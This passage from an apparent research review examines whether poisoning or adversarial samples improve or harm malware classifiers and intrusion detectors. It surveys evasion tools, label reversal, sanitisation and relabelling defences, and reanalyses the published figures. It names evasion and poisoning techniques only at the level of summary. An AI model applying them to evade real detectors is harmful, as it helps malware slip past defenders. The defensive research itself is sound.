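Defenders can also poison their own training data by adding mislabeled samples. *Threats to Adversarial Training for IDSs and Mitigation* (Chaitou, Robert and colleagues, 2022) points out that the defender usually generates the changed samples by computer and never runs them. Each one keeps the "attack" label of the original sample. If the change has destroyed the attack, the sample describes harmless traffic, and training on it teaches the detector to raise false alarms. Running every sample to check would avoid this, but it would take so much work that adversarial training would lose its main advantage.

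A change can also make an attack identical to a normal sample in feature space. The training data then contain the same features with both labels, and no detector can classify both samples correctly. Chaitou and colleagues call attacks that can be changed this way the best candidates for evasion, because a detector trained on the normal sample will probably classify them as normal.

They propose removing those normal samples from the training data or relabelling them as attacks, and focusing adversarial training on the best candidates. They report that an attack based on a generative adversarial network (GAN) evaded the strengthened detector much less often. A GAN pairs a model that generates samples with a second model that tries to tell them from real ones. However, real users may produce the same normal traffic that relabelling trains the detector to treat as an attack.

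### Better sorting of malware into families

Other studies report that training on modified or artificial malware improves a classifier on its ordinary task. *On deceiving malware classification with section injection* describes a way to inject bytes at random places in a malicious file without breaking it, and uses the method to attack five classifiers and to produce extra training samples. Training on the modified malware alongside the originals improved overall performance when the modifications combined injected random data with reordered file sections.

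The survey *Security through the Eyes of AI* (2025) covers similar work, in which researchers convert malware into images and use GANs to generate more. Lu and Li generated 2,250 artificial samples per class and reported a 6% increase in accuracy. Burks and colleagues got a 6% improvement from a GAN and 2% from a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model.

These results are weaker evidence about detection than they look. The section-injection study used 9,339 malicious files from 25 families and no benign files, and its classifiers had to name the family. A classifier can get better at telling one worm from another without getting better at telling worms from legitimate software. The study also couldn't measure a false positive rate, so it doesn't show whether the gain would come with more false alarms.

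### Samples meant to do harm

Kozák and Jureček provide the most useful test of accidental gains. They trained EMBER-type decision-tree models on up to 2,000 files, half of them malicious, and replaced some genuine files with files that evasion tools had changed but that they hadn't optimised for poisoning. At a contamination rate of 100%, changed files replaced one whole class, so a rate of 10% apparently means about 100 files in a set of 2,000.

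The model trained only on genuine files detected 62.44% of the malware in EMBER's test set at a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives the detection rates at 10% contamination. The "altered benign files" are harmless programs that the tools changed to look malicious.

| Tool and the detector it was aimed at | Altered benign files inserted | Altered malware inserted |
|---|---|---|
| AMG, choosing at random (decision trees) | 62.46% | 61.66% |
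| MAB-Malware (decision trees) | 61.87% | 60.39% |
| MAB-Malware (MalConv) | 62.93% | 61.50% |
| GAMMA (MalConv) | 60.92% | 63.84% |
| FGSM (MalConv) | 60.49% | 59.84% |
| PartialDOS (MalConv) | 60.64% | 61.40% |
| FullDOS (MalConv) | 59.58% | 62.44% |
| ExtendDOS (MalConv) | 63.70% | 61.64% |

Of the 16 models, four had a higher detection rate than the clean model, one had the same rate and 11 had a lower one. Only one of the four gains, GAMMA's 1.4 percentage points, came from inserting malware. The other three came from inserting benign files, and one of those was only 0.02 points.

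Kozák and Jureček don't explicitly state how they labeled the inserted files. They kept the two classes balanced as altered files replaced genuine ones, which suggests that they labeled altered malware as malicious and altered benign files as benign. If so, their procedure was the same as adversarial training except in its purpose, yet it lowered detection in most settings.

*BEBP* attacks intrusion detectors by inserting samples marked as normal. Among 90 comparisons with the unpoisoned models, it reports only one gain in accuracy, which was accidental. After five rounds, the accuracy of logistic regression on the NSL-KDD dataset rose from 85.4% to 88.2% on data drawn from the same source as the training data, but fell from 77.3% to 70.5% on the official test data. The gain had disappeared after ten rounds.

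Aryal and colleagues, who reversed the labels of randomly chosen files, come closest to explicitly claiming that careless poisoning helps. Two of their models did better with 20% of the labels reversed than with 10%. They say this happened because they didn't tailor the poisoning to the models, so adding more beyond some point "slightly improves the models' performance".

But both models still did worse than with correct labels. On the training data, the linear SVM's accuracy fell steadily, from 93.2% to 84.8% and then 78.6%. The low test score at 10% is therefore the unusual result, and the score at 20% may look like an improvement only because the 10% run went badly.

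### An error in the label-reversal test

The accuracy of Aryal and colleagues' multilayer perceptron rose from 71.9% for the clean model to 83.3% with 10% of the labels reversed. Before interpreting this increase, we have to address a problem in the published figures.

Accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of the test files belongs to the class counted as positive. For the clean models, this share is 35%, which matches the share of benign files. The recall in the tables is therefore the share of benign files that a model recognised, not the detection rate. The positive share rises to 38% with 10% of the training labels reversed, and to 41% for nearly every model with 20% reversed. Reversing 10% and 20% of the test labels would produce exactly these shares, although Aryal and colleagues describe the test data as unpoisoned.

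If the test labels were reversed too, much of the damage described in the previous section may not be real. The nearest-neighbour model's accuracy, for example, fell from 97.4% to 86.6%. With a tenth of the test labels wrong, it would have scored about 87.9% even if it still classified 97.4% of the files correctly, so the wrong labels could explain most of the drop.

The multilayer perceptron still shows a gain after this correction. Even if every wrong test label had counted in its favour, it would have classified 73.3% of the files correctly, more than the clean model did. The published figures convert to a detection rate that rose from about 69% to about 91% and a false positive rate that rose from 22% to 29%, though both later rates were measured against the partly wrong labels. This is by far the largest gain in any of these experiments, but the clean model was poor to begin with.

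### Chance and shifted thresholds

Kozák and Jureček's test set is large enough to rule out one form of chance, the simplest explanation for their gains. With 100,000 malicious test files, a detection rate near 62% has a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points, so the choice of test files can't explain a gain of 1.4 points.

A model trained on 2,000 files depends heavily on which 2,000 they are, and a different selection of genuine files might easily have moved the detection rate by a point or more. The 16 poisoned models give a rough idea of this variation. Their detection rates average 61.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If all 16 settings had the same true effect and the differences were random, we would expect the best model to reach about 63.8%, which is close to the 63.84% that GAMMA's model reached.

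This calculation shows that chance could explain the gain, but not that it did, because real differences between the tools would also contribute to the standard deviation. The harm could also be due to chance. All 16 models were compared with one clean model, and if that model happened to do unusually well, most of the others would score below it even if insertion had no effect. Training many clean models on different selections of files would settle whether chance explains either result.

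Inserting malicious samples can also raise detection merely by shifting the detector's effective threshold. Suppose a detector learns from 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign files, and somebody adds 1,000 more malicious files of the same kinds. If the detector estimates probabilities, this doubles every file's odds of being malicious. A file that had a 40% probability now has 57% and exceeds a 50% threshold. Detection rises, but so does the false positive rate, and raising the threshold to compensate undoes both changes, as in the earlier example of a threshold between two averages.

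This kind of change in class balance can't explain Kozák and Jureček's gains, because they kept equal numbers of malicious and benign files and measured every detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

A trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks could explain the isolated gain in accuracy in *BEBP*. The inserted samples pushed the boundary towards the malicious samples, which reduces false alarms and increases missed attacks. If the original model raised many false alarms, its accuracy could rise while its detection rate fell. Of the 6,820 samples on which accuracy rose, 2,000 were normal, enough for this trade-off to affect accuracy.

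### Correct labels and gaps in coverage

Careless insertion might also help because antivirus products, rather than attackers, usually assign the labels. An attacker who uploads ordinary malware to confuse a detector may therefore give its developers correctly labelled training data. Ling and colleagues consider it almost impossible to control the labelling, although the label-spoofing experiments show that attackers sometimes can with deliberate work.

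Even correctly labelled malware barely changes a detector that already recognises it, as the influence formula showed. To improve detection, the samples have to come from a part of feature space where the detector makes mistakes and has few training examples. Lengthened botnet flows meet both conditions, so adversarial training helps against them.

Kozák and Jureček's small detectors had gaps. Their second experiment used 30,000 training files, 15 times as many as in the first, along with altered files from all the tools. At 10% contamination, detection was 86.1% with altered malware, 83.9% with altered benign files and 86.4% with both. These rates were more than 20 percentage points higher than in the first experiment.

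On average, the small detectors didn't benefit most from the inserted files, as they should have if any malicious file could fill those gaps. This is probably because each inserted file replaced a genuine one. The test set consisted of ordinary files, so a genuine file covered more of it than an inserted one did. An attacker who uploads extra files doesn't remove any, which might turn out better for the defender.

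GAMMA and MAB-Malware both add content from benign programs to malware, but inserting MAB-Malware's samples lowered detection in both versions, to 60.4% and 61.5%. So unless the details of the added content matter a great deal, GAMMA's gain can't be explained by the detector learning not to trust such content.

These results also don't measure whether the models got better at detecting modified malware, which is the main benefit adversarial training is supposed to bring. Kozák and Jureček tested their poisoned models on ordinary malware, not on new files changed by the same tools. A model could have lost a point on the ordinary test set and still become much better at detecting files changed by GAMMA.

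### Noise

Random disturbances in training data can improve a model by preventing it from learning accidental details. Developers use them deliberately as a form of regularisation. *Data Augmentation Based Malware Detection using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes adding random noise to malware images, which gives the network more varied examples without the need to collect new files. The labels stay correct, so the network learns that small variations don't change the correct classification.

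Wrong labels are a different kind of noise, since the model learns something false from them. They can still regularise a model that fits its training data too closely. Aryal and colleagues' multilayer perceptron seems to be an example. With correct labels, it scored 19 points higher on the training files than on the test files. With 10% of the labels reversed, the gap shrank to half a point.

If this explanation is right, other models that scored much higher on training files than on test files should also have improved. Five of the eight models had a gap of at least 15 points. A rough correction for the reversed test labels suggests that 10% wrong labels improved three of these five: the multilayer perceptron, the random forest and the linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent. The other two, the decision tree and the simple perceptron, got worse. The three models with smaller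 gaps also got worse, two of them only slightly.

This pattern fits the idea loosely, but the correction assumes that the test labels were reversed at random, and each result seems to come from a single training run. Training an overfitted detector properly is also a simpler remedy than relying on accidental noise, and better settings would probably have achieved the same gain without any wrong labels.

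In Kozák and Jureček's experiment, every tool introduced noise into the training data, and detection fell in most cases. Noise alone therefore doesn't explain why detection rose in some settings.

### Samples that the defender removes

Carelessly made samples may be so unusual that the defender notices them. Removing suspicious samples from the data before training is called sanitisation. *Defending OC SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* tests a form of sanitisation for an anomaly detector that monitors system calls, which are programs' requests to the operating system. The detector represents each recording of a program's activity by how often each kind of call occurs.

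For each recording, the filter counts how many others lie within a distance of 0.3. A recording with at least 100 such neighbours belongs to a dense cluster, as does any recording close to one of these. The filter removes the rest as outliers. If it finds more than one dense cluster, it raises an alarm and leaves the decision to an expert.

An attacker who inserts a few dozen similar samples far from normal activity will lose them all, because they are too few to form a cluster. If the attacker inserts several hundred, they may form a second cluster and set off the alarm. Samples close to normal activity are harder to remove, but in this experiment they did no damage until their number passed a threshold.

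After filtering, the detector was about as accurate as before the attack, and slightly more accurate for one kind of intrusion. The researchers suggest that the filter had also removed noisy normal samples that didn't fit the general pattern. If so, the defender could have had the same gain by filtering without any poisoned samples. The attack would have contributed only if it prompted the defender to start cleaning the data.

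The gain could also have been due to chance. The public dataset contains 833 normal recordings. The test set consisted of a tenth of these and an equal number of attacks, about 166 recordings in total. At 85% accuracy, the standard error is almost three percentage points.

Sanitising training data can help the defender more against a sophisticated attack than a crude one. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, found that optimised poisoning samples were easy to filter out. These samples are optimised only to damage the learning algorithm and can take any valid feature values, so they end up far from genuine data. Cruder attacks that only reverse labels do less damage to an unprotected classifier, but they are much harder to detect because their features are those of real samples. They therefore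 do more harm than optimised attacks once the defender filters the data.

Apruzzese and colleagues add that some filters rely on the assumption that every poisoned sample noticeably affects training. That assumption may not hold when an attacker inserts a few samples to hide one piece of malware.

### Samples that the defender relabels

A defender who finds camouflaged malware can use it as adversarial training data. *Automated Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2017) presents KuafuDet, an Android system that looks for malicious apps its classifier has wrongly passed as benign. KuafuDet compares suspicious apps with known ones, corrects the labels of those it identifies as malware, and uses them in the next round of training.

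Chen and colleagues describe one such app, a malicious version of Polaris Office that declared seven permissions it never used. A classifier passed it as benign but flagged it when the researchers deleted the unused permissions. Training the next version of the detector on apps like this, correctly labeled as malicious, teaches it that those permissions are poor evidence that an app is harmless.

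KuafuDet raised accuracy under attack by at least 15%. Kozák and Jureček report that poisoning in the same study had lowered accuracy by up to 30%, so the increase was a recovery from the attack. The system shows how inserted malware can come to help the defender, but not that the defender ended up better off than without the attack.

### Poison that misses its target

An inserted sample can also fail because it ends up in the wrong part of feature space. Apruzzese and colleagues used this as a defence. The operator stores the training data in altered form and reverses the alteration just before training. If an attacker adds samples to the database without knowing this, the reversal distorts them.

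In their example, the operator doubles the duration of every flow and divides its bytes by ten before storing it. The attacker inserts a flow with a duration of 2 and 240 bytes, marked benign, so that the detector will accept malware that behaves this way. Before training, the system reverses both changes, which restores the genuine flows but gives the attacker's flow a duration of 1 and 2,400 bytes. If the duration is in seconds, the detector learns to accept 2,400 bytes per second instead of the 120 the attacker wanted.

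The poisoning attack did much less damage when the researchers repeated it with this defence in place. The effect of a misplaced sample depends on where it lands. If most flows with 2,400 bytes per second are legitimate, the benign label is correct for that region and may even help slightly. If other malware produces such flows, the sample makes the detector worse at catching that malware. The researchers measured the effect on the samples the attacker wanted to protect, so the experiment shows that missing the target reduces the damage, but not that it improves detection overall.

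The defence also depends on secrecy, but an attacker who can write to the database can probably read it too, and might notice that the stored flows look nothing like real traffic. The defence does not protect against an attacker who sends real traffic through the monitored network, because the system alters and restores those flows like any others.

Poisoning can fail even without such a defence if the attacker prepares the files for the wrong model. Kozák and Jureček suspect that this weakened their own attack, since six of their eight sets of changed files were made to evade MalConv, which reads raw bytes, while the poisoned model used EMBER's features. All three gains of more than 0.02 points did come from files aimed at MalConv. But the average detection rate was 61.6% both for those files and for the files aimed at decision trees. Aiming at the right kind of model made no visible difference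 here, because files prepared to evade a model aren't necessarily good at poisoning it.

### Whether gains extend to unseen attacks

Adversarial training is most reliable against the kind of change used in training. Apruzzese and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee detection of other changes. In the duration example, adding lengthened flows reduces the weight of duration but doesn't affect how the detector uses bytes, so a bot that sends more data instead of waiting longer could still evade it.

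Some attacks don't resemble the usual training samples at all. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) describes a test in which a tool inserted a malicious function into 13,560 benign programs. The tool builds the function by chaining together instructions already in the program, and the function runs just before the program exits. A detector trained on malware padded with benign content has learned to find malicious features despite the padding. There is little reason to expect that training to help here, because these programs are benign apart from the insertion, so nearly all their features are benign.

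Artificial samples carry another risk. *Security through the Eyes of AI* warns that a model trained on them may rely on features that real malware doesn't have, so the survey calls for rigorous tests on unseen samples. A GAN might leave a regular pattern in every image it generates. A classifier could then score well on artificial malware by recognising the pattern, without learning anything about new malware.

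If training on changed samples makes a detector rely less on a feature that many attacks exploit, it should help against all of them. Chaitou and colleagues' method is meant to do something similar by concentrating on attacks that lie close to normal traffic, whichever change brings them there. But the method requires the defender to know which changes leave an attack working, and an attacker may find one that the defender hasn't considered.
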